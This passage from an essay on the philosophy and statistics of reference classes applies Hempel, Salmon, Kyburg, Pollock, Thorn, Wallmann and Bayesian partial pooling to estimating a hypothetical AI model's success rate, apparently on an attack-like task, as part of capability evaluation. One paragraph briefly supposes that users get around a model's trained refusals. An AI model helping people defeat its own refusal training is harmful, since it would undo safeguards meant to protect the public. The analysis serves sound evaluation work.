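There is still a case for applying the rule to predictions. Before an attempt, nobody knows the outcome, so the clearest difference between the two questions disappears. Someone who knows that Jones's strain is resistant and knows the 4% rate for such strains, but still predicts recovery from the 95% rate, is ignoring relevant evidence. Total evidence and maximal specificity both rule out that estimate. But the example of the 10,000 *H*s shows that an estimate can pass Hempel's test and still be unreasonable, so for predictions the rule is better at excluding classes than at approving them.

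The adaptation also has to drop the demand that *r* be close to 1, because a low probability of success can matter a great deal to someone assessing risk. Wesley Salmon, who later proposed a rival account of statistical explanation, thought the demand was wrong even for explanations. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, but almost all colds clear up within a week anyway, so the vitamin doesn't explain the recovery despite the high probability. In *Hempel's Conception of Inductive Inference in Inductive-Statistical Explanation*, Salmon asked whether Hempel's explanations are arguments whose conclusions we should accept or statements of how strongly some evidence supports a claim. On the second reading, a probability of 18% is as legitimate as one of 95%.

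### Coffa's objection

In *Hempel's Ambiguity* (1974), Coffa argued that Hempel had run into the old reference class problem and given up too much to escape it. A deductive explanation can be true regardless of what anyone knows, and calling one well confirmed means that we have good reason to think it is true. But Hempel allows statistical explanations only relative to *K*, so there is nothing we could have reason to believe is a true statistical explanation. Coffa compares this to defining a well-confirmed chair without any idea of what a chair is.

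In Coffa's example, most Texans are millionaires, most philosophers aren't, and Jones is a Texan philosopher. We can use the rate for Texan philosophers to judge whether Jones is a millionaire, but some further fact about him, perhaps the moment of his birth, may pick out a narrower class with a different rate. Coffa thinks it plausible that there is always another such fact. If so, we can apply Hempel's requirement only because we know so little about Jones, and an all-knowing God would have no statistical explanations.

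Salmon agreed in *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa* (1974). He suspected that Hempel was tacitly assuming determinism, which would make each statistical explanation a deductive one with some premises missing.

Coffa considers a defense of Hempel, that an explanation is whatever informed scientists would accept as one. He objects that their acceptance doesn't make something an explanation, just as in Abraham Lincoln's joke, calling a dog's tail a leg doesn't make it one. That seems right, since scientists can agree on an explanation and later find it mistaken.

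Hempel has a better reply in his own radon example. If current physics is right, no earlier fact about a radon atom changes its chance of decaying in the next hour. Someone who knew everything about the past would still have to use that chance, so the explanation wouldn't depend on ignorance. Coffa himself points out that a rule that worked for every *K* would also work when *K* contained all truths, and would then define a true statistical explanation. He also found a gap in Hempel's proof that the 1968 version does work for every *K*. The radon reply may work for explanations in physics, but it helps little with Jones's recovery, which probably depended on things his doctors didn't know.

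Coffa also points out that contradictory explanations are easy to prevent by requiring that the event actually happened. Hempel's 1968 paper includes that requirement, so Coffa infers that Hempel's real difficulty was the choice of reference class. Hempel's own reason for wanting more than this requirement is that, even if we may explain only Jones's recovery, we would have been equally ready to explain his failure to recover.

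Coffa wanted to replace *K* with laws of nature, so that a feature would be relevant if a law connects it with the outcome, whether or not anyone knows of the connection. Railton (1978) developed an account in which an explanation describes the chance process that produced the event. This account requires objective chances, but not maximal specificity or *K*. For an AI model, the objective chance would be the model's own chance of success.

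The evaluators don't know that chance, so these proposals can't give them an estimate. Coffa's objection is also a weak reason not to use Hempel's rule to make one, because a probability meant to guide a decision ought to change when people learn something relevant, as the doctors did when the laboratory report arrived.

### Both versions applied to the new model

Hempel and these critics discuss patients, atoms and bridges, but the problem has the same structure for AI models. Developer A's new model belongs to four classes with observed success rates of 14%, 8%, 25% and 18%. To apply the rule, the evaluators must first treat these rates as accepted laws. This is a large assumption, because Hempel distinguishes a law from a report on a finite sample, and the four rates are sample reports.

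For a single model such as A3, inferring a law from a sample is fairly safe, because the model could attempt the task indefinitely under the same conditions. This inference is harder to make for the class of developer A's models, because the long-run rate for the class depends on what A builds next. If all of A's future models use extended reasoning, the records of A1 and A2 may be a very poor guide to them.

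Suppose the evaluators accept all four rates anyway. Both versions of the rule exclude 8%, 14% and 25%, because the new model also belongs to the narrower class of A's models with extended reasoning, where the rate is 18%.

The two versions give different results for the 18%. The evaluators also know the new model's size, release date and name, and each places it in a narrower class for which *K* contains no success rate. The 1965 wording forbids the inference, because it requires *K* to contain those rates and all of them to be 18%. One of the narrower classes consists of this model's own attempts, so without a theory that supplied that class's rate, the evaluators could satisfy the 1965 version only by first measuring what they were trying to estimate. Under the 1968 wording, the evaluators can ignore any feature for which they have no rate, so the inference is allowed.

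The verdict also depends on which rates the evaluators accept.

| What the evaluators accept | Estimate allowed in 1965 | Estimate allowed in 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| All four rates | none | 18% |
| All except the 18% | none | none |
| Only the 14% for all models and the 25% for extended reasoning | none | 25% |
| All four rates, and a theory that no other known feature matters | 18% | 18% |

The second row matters if developer A objects that the 18% comes from a single model and so isn't a law about its reasoning models. If the evaluators agree, they would still accept 8% for A's models and 25% for models with extended reasoning, and the new model belongs to both classes. The 1968 version then requires a rate for A's models with extended reasoning, which the evaluators no longer have, so it allows neither figure. To get an estimate of 8%, the developer would also have to persuade the evaluators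 to reject the 25%.

The permission to ignore features without a known rate is more worrying. Suppose a laboratory reports that Jones's strain is resistant, but nobody has recovery figures for resistant strains. Under the 1968 version, the doctor can still use the 95% recovery rate. Similarly, if developer A had trained the new model on thousands of records of real break-ins, and no earlier model had had such training, the 18% estimate would still be allowed. The training could be ignored even though it would be the feature most likely to make the old rate misleading. The 1965 version would block the estimate, but under that version the model's name alone would also be enough to block it.

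The new model's ten failures raise the same problem as the 10,000 *H*s. If the evaluators regard them as only a sample, *K* contains no rate for attempts by this model, and the estimate stays at 18% under the 1968 version. If they accept a rate of zero as a law, the model's own attempts form the narrowest class and the estimate falls to 0%. The failures are some evidence for a lower rate but far from proof of a zero rate, and Hempel's rule cannot give them that intermediate weight.

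## Which class should be used when data are thin or classes conflict?

Hempel's rule excludes the three wider classes in the example, but whether it allows the remaining class, with its 18% rate, depends on the version of the rule. The rule also doesn't account for how many attempts a rate is based on. Later philosophers tried to say how narrow a class should be and what to do when it has few recorded cases. None of the writers below discusses tests of AI models, so applying their rules to developer A's new model goes beyond what they claimed.

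### Salmon's broadest homogeneous class

Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Salmon objects in *Statistical Explanation* that this tells us to maximise both narrowness and reliability, even though a narrower class usually has fewer cases to count. He recommends instead the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. A class is homogeneous if no relevant feature divides it into parts with different frequencies of the outcome.

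A feature *F* is statistically relevant to success *S* within a class *R* if

P(*S* | *R* and *F*) ≠ P(*S* | *R*)

To estimate the chance that John Smith will be alive in ten years, we should consider his age, his dangerous job and his advanced lung cancer, but ignore his blue eyes and his licence plate. Dividing the cases by eye colour would leave fewer in each class without changing the survival rate. We should also exclude features that already imply the outcome, as Hempel's 1968 rule does.

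Sometimes a feature is relevant only because it tends to accompany another one. In that case the second feature, *G*, screens off the first:

P(*S* | *R* and *F* and *G*) = P(*S* | *R* and *G*) ≠ P(*S* | *R* and *F*)

*G* screens off *F* if, once we know *G*, learning *F* doesn't change the probability. In the invented example, developer A's models succeed in 8% of attempts and developer B's in 20%, but B has two models with extended reasoning and A has only one. Models without extended reasoning succeed in 3% of attempts for both developers. If the developers' reasoning models also had equal rates, extended reasoning would screen off the developer. It doesn't, because the rate for reasoning models is 18% for A and 28.5% for B.

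If that gap is real, the developer is relevant among reasoning models and Salmon's rule gives 18%. If the gap is due to chance, dividing by developer only discards data, and the rule gives 25%. A gap at least this large would appear about one time in twenty if all three reasoning models had the same true rate, so the results don't clearly settle which estimate the rule gives.

A class is strictly homogeneous if no feature could divide it even in principle, regardless of what anyone knows. Salmon thinks this may be true of the atoms in a radioactive sample. He calls a class epistemically homogeneous if we know or suspect that some feature would divide it but don't know which, and practically homogeneous if we know which feature matters but sorting the cases would be too much trouble. A3's hundred attempts are practically homogeneous, because nobody can tell what a random seed will do without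 running the attempt.

Developer A's reasoning models are at best epistemically homogeneous. Salmon's rule, like Hempel's 1968 rule, would still let evaluators use A3's class for a model trained on records of real break-ins. In important cases, Salmon advises trying to learn more to make the class more homogeneous.

Even with complete knowledge, we might not get a single answer. Salmon imagines a series of draws from an urn in which a quarter of the prime-numbered draws and three quarters of the even-numbered draws are red. Both classes could be homogeneous and equally broad. The second draw belongs to both, but 2 is the only even prime, so the overlap has no long-run frequency.

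### Kyburg's intervals

Kyburg replaced single rates with intervals, which are wide when the record is short. Two intervals conflict if neither contains the other, even if they overlap. *Computing Reference Classes* (online 2013) summarises his rule that a class is better than a broader class containing it, unless its own interval contains the broader class's interval. The narrower class is therefore better when the intervals conflict, but the broader class is better when the narrower class's interval is merely vaguer.

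The later version that Kyburg developed with Choh Man Teng adds a rule for conflicts in which neither class contains the other. The estimate then runs from the smaller of the two lower bounds to the larger of the two upper bounds.

In the first column below, A3 has its usual hundred attempts. In the second, the evaluators know only that one of five attempts by A's reasoning models succeeded. Kyburg, in *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* (online 2013), allows statistics from a handbook or a dependable colleague, so both columns use the same intervals for the wider classes, assumed to come from a trusted report.

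| Reference class | 95% interval, A3's record is 18 in 100 | 95% interval, A3's record is 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All six earlier models | 11–17% | 11–17% |
| Developer A's models | 5–12% | 5–12% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| A's models with extended reasoning | 12–27% | 4–62% |
| **Result of Kyburg and Teng's rules** | **12–27%** | **5–30%** |

In the first column, the interval for A's reasoning models conflicts with each of the others. We use it because it belongs to the narrowest class.

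In the second column, 4–62% contains all the other intervals, so it can't eliminate any of them. The intervals for A's models and for reasoning models both conflict with the one for all six models, and eliminate it because they belong to narrower classes. These two intervals also conflict with each other, but neither class contains the other, so the rules combine them into 5–30%, which replaces 4–62% because it is more precise. An evaluator with a 10% threshold still can't tell whether the new model is above or below it, and the rules give no reason to favor any figure within the range.

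Kyburg's system didn't always combine conflicting intervals this way. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives the example of Fred, who has high cholesterol and smokes heavily. If we know only that 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, Kyburg's system gives Fred a 15% probability of getting it. If we then learn that 9% of heavy smokers get it, the version of the system described in the paper gives an interval from 0 to 1. The paper objects that Fred still needs guidance when the evidence conflicts, which seems right.

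Its own method treats every possible world compatible with what we know as equally likely, and the probability of an event is the share of those worlds in which it happens. This requires no reference class, but van Fraassen's cube factory shows how much the result can depend on which possibilities we treat as equally likely.

Combining intervals can also make an estimate too vague. In Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg's *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (online 2013), someone finds soft red berries in a particular region on a rainy day. Past samples suggest that 70–90% of red berries are good to eat, as are 70–75% of berries from that region, 35–45% of soft ones and 30–50% of those picked in the rain. Kyburg's earlier procedure gives an estimate of 30–90%. The modified procedure lets a narrower interval replace any wider one that contains it, and gives 35–75%. Both procedures give 5–30% for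 the new AI model.

Christian Wallmann has criticised Kyburg and Teng's rules because a tiny change in one interval can completely change the result. This happens in the first column of the table, where the intervals come from Wilson's method, a standard approximation. An exact method gives lower bounds of 11.0% for A's reasoning models and 11.3% for all six models. The first interval then contains the second, so the two no longer conflict and the rules give the more precise one. The estimate changes from 12–27% to 11–17%, although the counts are the same.

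Wallmann also objects that the rules treat all values in an interval alike. He borrows an example from Stone in which 51% of the balls a company orders are red, while the share for its Taiwan division is between 1% and 52%. The intervals don't conflict, so the rules give 51% for a ball from a Taiwanese urn, which favors betting on red. But that bet is bad for nearly every possible share in the Taiwan division.

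### Pollock and Thorn on narrower classes

John Pollock treated direct inference as defeasible, meaning that we may accept its conclusion until we learn something that undermines it. If 25% of attempts by reasoning models succeed, we may give the new model a 25% probability of success. We must withdraw that estimate if we learn that the new model belongs to a narrower class with a success rate of 18%, but not if we know only that narrower classes exist.

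Pollock supported this by counting subsets. About 99% of the subsets of a set of ten million objects have within 0.08% of five million members. By similar reasoning, nearly every large subset of a class has about the same success rate as the whole class. He concluded that if we know nothing else about a narrower class, we should expect it to have about the same rate as the wider one.

He used the same approach to combine two overlapping classes when nobody knows the rate in the overlap. His formula is easiest to follow in odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds of success are 0.163 across all six models. They are 0.53 times as high for A's models and 2.05 times as high for reasoning models. The estimated odds for A's reasoning models are therefore 0.163 × 0.53 × 2.05 ≈ 0.18, a probability of 15%.

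That is close to A3's 18%, but the formula assumes that models using extended reasoning account for the same share of each developer's failures, and likewise for successes. This is false in the example, where they account for 30% of A's failures and 60% of B's.

Thorn, in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*, notes that philosophers from Venn onwards have preferred narrower classes without arguing much for it. He offers an argument based on accuracy. Suppose a forecaster can't tell the cases in a class apart and so gives them all the same probability *v*. If a share *f* of them succeed, and the penalty for each forecast is its squared distance from the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), the average penalty is

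*f*(1 − *v*)² + (1 − *f*)*v*² = *f*(1 − *f*) + (*v* − *f*)²

The average penalty is lowest when *v* equals *f*. For A3's hundred attempts, a forecast of 18% has an average penalty of 0.148. Forecasting 25%, the rate for reasoning models, adds 0.005, and forecasting 8%, the rate for A's models, adds 0.010. Thorn proves that matching the frequency is best under every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which people can't expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs.

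A forecaster who knows the rates in narrower classes therefore does at least as well overall by using them. Thorn argues that this holds even if a few cases matter more than the rest, because any sign by which the forecaster could recognise those cases would define a narrower class, to which the theorem also applies.

The theorem requires known frequencies and concerns total accuracy over a class. It supports using 18% for A3's attempts, but the evaluators don't know whether the new model succeeds as often as A3. However, Thorn says we can ignore the class containing only the case itself when we have no information about its frequency, so the new model's name doesn't block the inference as it did under Hempel's 1965 rule.

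Thorn proposes using the expected rate for a narrow class when its actual rate is uncertain. He calculates it by treating the narrow class as one of the many subsets of the wider class that have the same size. Suppose 25 of the hundred soldiers in a company are sergeants or corporals, and the share of these ranks in its ten-person command unit is either 20% or 30%. Ten-person subsets of the company with a 20% share are slightly more common than those with a 30% share, so the expected share is just under 25%.

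### Wallmann's alternative and a difficulty for Bayesians

Wallmann showed that Thorn's method can behave strangely, giving a lower estimate when one of the possible shares is raised. If the share in the command unit is either 20% or 50%, the estimate is 24.6%. If we replace the 50% with 60%, the estimate falls to 21.6%, because subsets with a 60% share are so rare that the method gives that possibility almost no weight.

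His diagnosis applies to Pollock as well. Nearly all subsets of a class resemble the whole, but people don't choose reference classes arbitrarily. They usually choose a class because they suspect that its defining feature affects the outcome, and they are often right. American smoking rates, for instance, differ greatly by age, education and income, even though most random groups of Americans would smoke at close to the national rate.

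Wallmann therefore suggests starting from how much rates vary among the subclasses that people actually use. He calls this the natural distribution and uses it as a Bayesian prior, which the narrow class's own record then revises. In a simple version for A's reasoning models, suppose the 25% rate for all reasoning models gets as much weight as ten attempts. After *s* successes in *n* attempts by A's reasoning models, the estimate is

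(*s* + 2.5) / (*n* + 10)

One success in five gives an estimate of 23%, and 18 in a hundred gives 19%. The wider class matters less as the narrow class's record grows. This method handles thin data more sensibly than Kyburg's, because a small change in the record never makes the estimate jump from one class's rate to another's.

The method also gives the new model's ten failures an intermediate weight, which Hempel's rule couldn't do. If A3's 18% counts as much as ten attempts, the estimate for the new model is 9%. If it counts as much as fifty, the estimate is 15%, so the weight determines whether the estimate is above or below the 10% threshold. Wallmann leaves measuring the natural distribution to later research, while partial pooling estimates a weight of this kind from the data.

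Many Bayesians accept some version of David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which anyone who knows an event's chance should use it as their credence unless they also have "inadmissible" evidence, such as a report of the outcome. This exception creates a further difficulty for them, as *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles* (Wallmann and Hawthorne, 2018) shows that on any Bayesian account of direct inference, several kinds of seemingly innocent statements are inadmissible.

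A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model's chance of success is 18%, gives rain tomorrow a probability of 30%, and treats the two as independent. A reliable colleague then says that either both will happen or neither will. The evaluator's credence in success must now fall to about 9%, even though the colleague's statement seems to reveal nothing about the model. The probability of both was 0.18 × 0.30 = 0.054 and the probability of neither was 0.82 × 0.70 = 0.574, so the new credence is 0.054/0.628.

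*Admissibility and Bayesian direct inference* (2020) finds that the problem persists in a rigorous framework for probabilities of probabilities, so it doesn't come from speaking loosely about them. This is a bigger problem for the principle than for the evaluator, who can still calculate the 9%. But a Bayesian can't simply say "use the known rate unless you have inadmissible evidence" and rely on intuition to recognise that evidence.

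### Cheng's proposal for courts

Judges also have to choose reference classes. Charles Shonubi was caught smuggling heroin through a New York airport in 1991, and his sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. The trial judge estimated this from the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. Shonubi also belonged to the class of all smugglers caught there and, because of his day job, to the class of toll collectors.

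In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng argued that choosing a reference class is like choosing which variables to include in a statistical model, a problem for which statisticians already have methods. A court need not find the best possible class, because each side can propose one and the court can compare them. One way to do so is Akaike's information criterion:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of rates we estimate from the data, and *L* is the probability of the observed results if those rates are correct. A lower score is better. Dividing a class never makes the fit worse, because each part gets its own best-fitting rate, but some of the improvement comes from fitting chance variation. Akaike showed that, on average and with enough data, this inflates ln *L* by about one for each rate, and the 2*k* term corrects for it.

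The criterion gives these scores for the six earlier models:

| How the six models are grouped | Rates estimated | ln *L* | AIC | Estimate for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 1 | −243.0 | 488.0 | 14% |
| By developer | 2 | −233.8 | 471.5 | 8% |
| By extended reasoning | 2 | −209.1 | 422.2 | 25% |
| By extended reasoning, with only the reasoning models split by developer | 3 | −207.1 | 420.2 | 18% |
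| Each model alone | 6 | −206.1 | 424.3 | none |

The three-rate grouping scores best, which supports the 18% figure. But it scores only about two points better than grouping by extended reasoning alone, a difference statisticians generally treat as weak evidence. The criterion clearly rejects developer A's preferred 8%, so it would help a court choose between the two sides' proposals.

The usual objection is that the criterion selects the grouping that predicts best on average, whereas a court or an evaluator wants to know about one case. A grouping can predict most attempts well and still be wrong for an unusual model. The criterion also compares only groupings based on features that somebody recorded. If nobody had noted which models were trained on records of break-ins, no grouping could use that feature.

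The last row of the table shows a further problem for AI models. The calculation treats 600 attempts as 600 independent pieces of evidence, and its score estimates how well a grouping would predict more attempts by the same six models, but the evaluators want to predict attempts by a seventh. A3 is A's only reasoning model, so anything peculiar to A3 looks like an effect of its developer.

### Causes, and classes chosen to suit a conclusion

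Causal knowledge can help when there are too few models to compare. For example, evaluators could run A3 with extended reasoning switched off and everything else unchanged. If its success rate fell from 18% to about 3%, they would have good evidence that extended reasoning causes many of its successes. That would give them reason to expect extended reasoning to affect the new model's success rate too, though perhaps not by the same amount.

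Evaluators can't run a comparable experiment on the developer, because nobody can have developer B build A3. But they can still ask what might explain the gap. If A trains its models to refuse tasks that look like attacks, the gap should persist for new models with the same training, but it may disappear for users who get around the refusals. If A's models instead lack a skill the task requires, getting around refusals won't help.

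A feature can be useful for prediction without being a cause. A falling barometer predicts storms without causing them, and keeps doing so as long as nobody tampers with it. Knowing the cause of such a pattern helps us judge when it will stop holding, which matters here because a new model might break the patterns seen in earlier ones.

Requiring a causal reason for the choice of class also makes it harder to pick a class because of the estimate it gives. If evaluators record ten yes-or-no features of a new model, they can use or ignore each one, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible classes. Many will be empty or nearly empty, but someone who wants a low estimate can search the rest. Suppose every earlier model had the same true rate of 14%, and a developer looked at ten separate classes of a hundred attempts each. The chance that at least one class would show a rate of 8% or less is about 40%.

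Some of the rules in this section limit that kind of search. Salmon forbids using the outcomes to define a class. Kyburg adds that once we know the results of a larger sample, a smaller sample drawn from it no longer counts, so a developer couldn't report only the fifty attempts that went well. Kyburg and Pollock also restrict classes that join unrelated groups with "or", but this can exclude useful classes. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* gives the example of a doctor who knows only a combined rate of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic illness, for babies from two distinct populations. A ban on such classes would stop the doctor from using that rate.

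Evaluators can't use a formal rule to determine whether someone chose "models by developer A" for a good reason or because it gives a rate of 8%. They can guard against choosing a class for its rate by writing down the class, and their causal reason for using it, before anyone calculates the rates. It is too late for that in the example, because the six models' results made extended reasoning look important. The evaluators can still report the rate for every class they considered and check their chosen grouping against a model whose results didn't influence the choice.

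## How does statistical pooling of earlier results work, and what does it assume?

Wallmann's method needs a weight for the earlier models' record, and statisticians can estimate one from how much those models differ from one another.

Two simpler methods need no weight. Complete pooling assumes that all models have the same success rate. Adding the new model's ten failures to the six hundred earlier attempts gives 84 successes in 610, or 13.8%, but this estimate depends almost entirely on other models' attempts. No pooling uses only the new model's own attempts, which gives a rate of 0 in 10, or 0%, and ignores the evidence from other models. Partial pooling moves the new model's own rate towards the group's average by an amount that the data determine.

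### Exchangeability

All three methods rest on a judgement that the subjectivist Bruno de Finetti called exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable for someone who thinks their order and labels carry no information about their outcomes. For example, ten upcoming attempts by A3 are exchangeable for an evaluator if all sequences with the same number of successes seem equally probable to them, so that success on only attempts one and four seems as probable as success on only attempts six and nine.

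De Finetti proved in the 1930s that this judgement is enough to justify calculating with an unknown rate. If the attempts are exchangeable and could continue indefinitely, the probability of a particular sequence of *n* attempts with *s* successes must have the form

P = ∫ θ^*s* (1 − θ)^(*n* − *s*) d*F*(θ)

Someone who thought the attempts were independent, with a fixed success rate θ, and whose uncertainty about θ was described by *F*, would calculate this same probability. So a subjectivist who doesn't believe in objective chances can still calculate as if A3 had one.

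Rearranging the attempts within one model's record doesn't change what an evaluator expects, but moving ten successes from B3's record to A1's would change what the evaluator expects from both models. De Finetti called this condition partial exchangeability. It is weaker than exchangeability across all six hundred earlier attempts, and under it each model has its own unknown rate.

To learn about the new model from the others, the evaluator must also judge that the models themselves are exchangeable. This requires having no reason, before seeing any results, to expect a higher rate from one model than from another. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, describe the corresponding assumption for clinical trials, that the earlier trials and the current one are a random sample from a population of trials.

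This restates the choice of reference class as a judgement about symmetry. An evaluator who expects extended reasoning to help can't treat the new model as exchangeable with all six earlier ones, but might treat it as exchangeable with A3, B2 and B3. The assumption is weaker in this form, because exchangeable models can have different rates as long as nobody can tell in advance which will be higher. It is also clearer what would undermine it, such as training on records of real break-ins, or a trend of later models being better than earlier ones. Two evaluators with the same data can still disagree about whether the models are exchangeable.

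### How variation between models sets the weight

The standard calculation has two layers, one for attempts and one for models. If a model's rate is θ, the probability of *y* successes in *n* attempts is proportional to

θ^*y* (1 − θ)^(*n* − *y*)

The rates themselves vary between models. Statisticians often describe that variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose height at θ is proportional to

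θ^(*a* − 1) (1 − θ)^(*b* − 1)

Multiplying the two expressions, as Bayes's theorem requires, gives θ^(*a* + *y* − 1) (1 − θ)^(*b* + *n* − *y* − 1). This is another beta curve, with *a* + *y* in place of *a* and *b* + *n* − *y* in place of *b*. The earlier models have the same effect as *a* extra successes and *b* extra failures by the new model. Since the average of a beta curve is *a*/(*a* + *b*), the estimate for the new model is (*a* + *y*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

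Now write *m* for the group's average, *a*/(*a* + *b*), and κ for the sum *a* + *b*. The same estimate becomes

estimate = [κ/(κ + *n*)] × *m* + [*n*/(κ + *n*)] × (*y*/*n*)

So the group's average counts as much as κ attempts by the new model. Carnap's λ did the same job, with an even split in the place of *m*. The difference is that evaluators can now estimate κ, because it depends on *V*, the variance of the rates between models:

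*V* = *m*(1 − *m*)/(κ + 1), and so κ = *m*(1 − *m*)/*V* − 1

If every model had the same rate, *V* would be zero and κ infinite, which is complete pooling. If every model either always succeeded or always failed, *V* would be *m*(1 − *m*) and κ zero, which is no pooling. (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write out this two-layer model for AI test results, though they pool over one model's tasks instead of over models.)

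The observed rates vary more than the true ones because chance affects each record. With *n* attempts per model, chance adds roughly *m*(1 − *m*)/*n* to the variance. The six earlier models' observed rates have an average of 0.14 and a variance of 0.0165. Chance accounts for about 0.0012 of this variance, leaving 0.0153 for *V*, which makes κ about 6.9. The average therefore counts as about seven attempts, of which 0.96 are successes. Adding ten failures gives 0.96/16.9, or 5.7%.

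### The same calculation in different classes

The evaluators can do the same calculation within each of the narrower classes.

| Class of earlier models | Average rate | Standard deviation between models | Attempts the average counts as (κ) | Complete pooling with the ten failures | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 14% | 12.4 points | 7 | 13.8% | 5.7% |
| Developer A's | 8% | 8.3 points | 10 | 7.7% | 3.9% |
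| With extended reasoning | 25% | 5.5 points | 61 | 24.2% | 21.5% |
| A's with extended reasoning | 18% | unknown | unknown | 16.4% | none |

The reasoning models resemble one another, so their average gets as much weight as 61 attempts would, and ten failures barely shift the estimate away from it. When all six models are pooled, they vary so much that their average gets less weight than the new model's own record.

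Under partial pooling, the choice of class eventually matters less, because enough attempts by the new model would outweigh any class. The analyst still has to choose one, and after only ten attempts the estimates range from 3.9% to 21.5%, a slightly wider gap than under complete pooling. The new model would have to fail 92 times in a row before the estimate based on reasoning models fell below 10%, and by then the other two estimates would be under 1%.

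The 5.7% estimate is also suspect because it ignores the evaluators' knowledge that the new model uses extended reasoning. The six rates fall into two groups, at 2–4% and 18–32%, and ten straight failures are much more typical of the lower group. The calculation therefore treats the new model as if it probably belonged with A1, A2 and B1, none of which use extended reasoning.

### Adding extended reasoning as a predictor

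Evaluators can give the calculation that information without discarding any models. They usually do so in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success:

log[θ/(1 − θ)] = β₀ + β₁*R* + *u*

*R* is 1 for a model with extended reasoning and 0 for a model without it, and *u* is the model's deviation from the value expected for its type. The observed odds of success are about 11 times as high with extended reasoning as without, and β₁ accounts for this gap. If the β₁ term were left out, *u* would have to account for the gap as well. With the term included, *u* only has to account for the modest spread among the reasoning models, since the other three models differ from one another by less than chance alone would usually produce.

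The evaluators now need to assume only what Hatswell and colleagues call conditional exchangeability, which here means that the models are exchangeable once we have allowed for extended reasoning. With the same data and general method, the new model's estimate rises from 5.7% to the low twenties only because the formula now includes extended reasoning. The evaluators now choose which predictors to include instead of choosing a reference class.

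This approach has an advantage over dropping the models that lack extended reasoning. If deviations are about equally large for both types of model, all six models help to estimate their size. The evaluators could add the developer as another predictor, but they would then be fitting three quantities to six models, which leaves little evidence about the size of *u*.

Adding every available feature can also make estimates worse. In *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* (2026), Jesse, Uschner and colleagues simulated clinical trials in which the old and new patients differed in a characteristic that had no effect on the outcome. Adjusting for that characteristic made the results less precise with all three methods they tested, though it didn't bias them.

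### Why the number of models matters more than the number of attempts

If *M* earlier models make *n* attempts each, the variance of the estimated class average is approximately

*V*/*M* + *m*(1 − *m*)/(*Mn*)

More attempts per model reduce only the part that contains *n*, whereas more models reduce both parts. For the class of all six models, the difference is large:

| Earlier evidence | Total attempts | Standard error of the class average |
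|---|---|---|
| 6 models, 100 attempts each | 600 | 5.2 points |
| 6 models, 1,000 attempts each | 6,000 | 5.1 points |
| 60 models, 10 attempts each | 600 | 2.1 points |

Running ten times as many attempts with the same six models would reduce the estimate's error by only a tenth of a point, while spreading the original six hundred attempts over sixty models would more than halve it. Evaluators can run more attempts, but they can't test more comparable models than developers have built. Even if they knew the average rate perfectly, the new model's own rate would typically differ from it by about 12 points.

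The shortage of models affects κ even more than it affects the average. The three reasoning models' observed rates have a standard deviation of 7 points. If such rates follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for that standard deviation runs from 3.6 to 44 points. The lower end is less than chance alone would produce in records of a hundred attempts, so the three models might have the same underlying rate. The upper end exceeds the largest standard deviation possible for rates that average 25%.

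The estimate for the new model depends heavily on where in that range the true value lies. It is 21.5% if the true rates have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, 16% if the standard deviation is 10 points, and 7% if it is 20. A careful Bayesian therefore gives *V* a prior distribution instead of plugging in one value, as the table above does. With three models, that prior strongly affects the answer, so the evaluators need to report it and explain where it came from.

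### Conditions for borrowing from earlier trials

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for fifty years, because trials of treatments for children or rare diseases often can't recruit enough patients. In 1976 the British statistician Stuart Pocock proposed combining a trial's control group, the patients who don't get the new treatment, with the control group of an earlier trial. He set six conditions for doing so. *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* (Weru, Calderazzo and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of 23 mid-stage trials that borrowed outside data had assessed each condition. Pocock wrote only about patients, so the last column of this table extends his conditions to the invented example.

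| Pocock's condition | Trials that assessed it, of 23 | Counterpart for AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Same control treatment | 17 | Same prompts, tools and computing budget |
| Same rules for who can take part | 4 | Same rules for which models to test |
| Same way of measuring the outcome | 15 | Same definition of success |
| Similar patients | 7 | Similar models |
| Same organisation and investigators | 0 | Same evaluators |
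| No other reason to expect a different result | 1 | Nothing else known, such as unusual training data |

Five of the 23 trials reported no assessment. According to *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration sometimes cite Pocock's conditions, though other writers consider them stringent. Hatswell and colleagues say earlier data only occasionally meet the conditions exactly. They add that even trials that look alike can differ because of "drift", for instance when general patient care has improved. They would allow complete pooling only when the old and new control groups come from essentially the same study.

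Hatswell and colleagues explain that statisticians concentrate on control groups because the new treatment usually changes from one trial to the next, while the control treatment is more likely to stay the same. A new AI model differs from its predecessors, so using their results to evaluate it is more like using results from an older drug. The methods still apply, but evaluators have less reason to expect the old and new results to agree.

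### The power prior

Where the old data are relevant but not fully trusted, a statistician can simply count them for less. Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed the power prior in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data at each possible rate θ, to a power *w* between 0 and 1:

prior for θ ∝ (likelihood of the old data)^*w* × (initial prior)

At *w* = 0 the old data have no effect, and at *w* = 1 each old attempt counts as much as a new one. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) explains that for values in between, *n* old attempts count as roughly *wn* new ones.

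Suppose the evaluators start from a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, and borrow the reasoning models' 75 successes in 300 attempts. After the new model's ten failures, the estimate is

(1 + 75*w*) / (12 + 300*w*)

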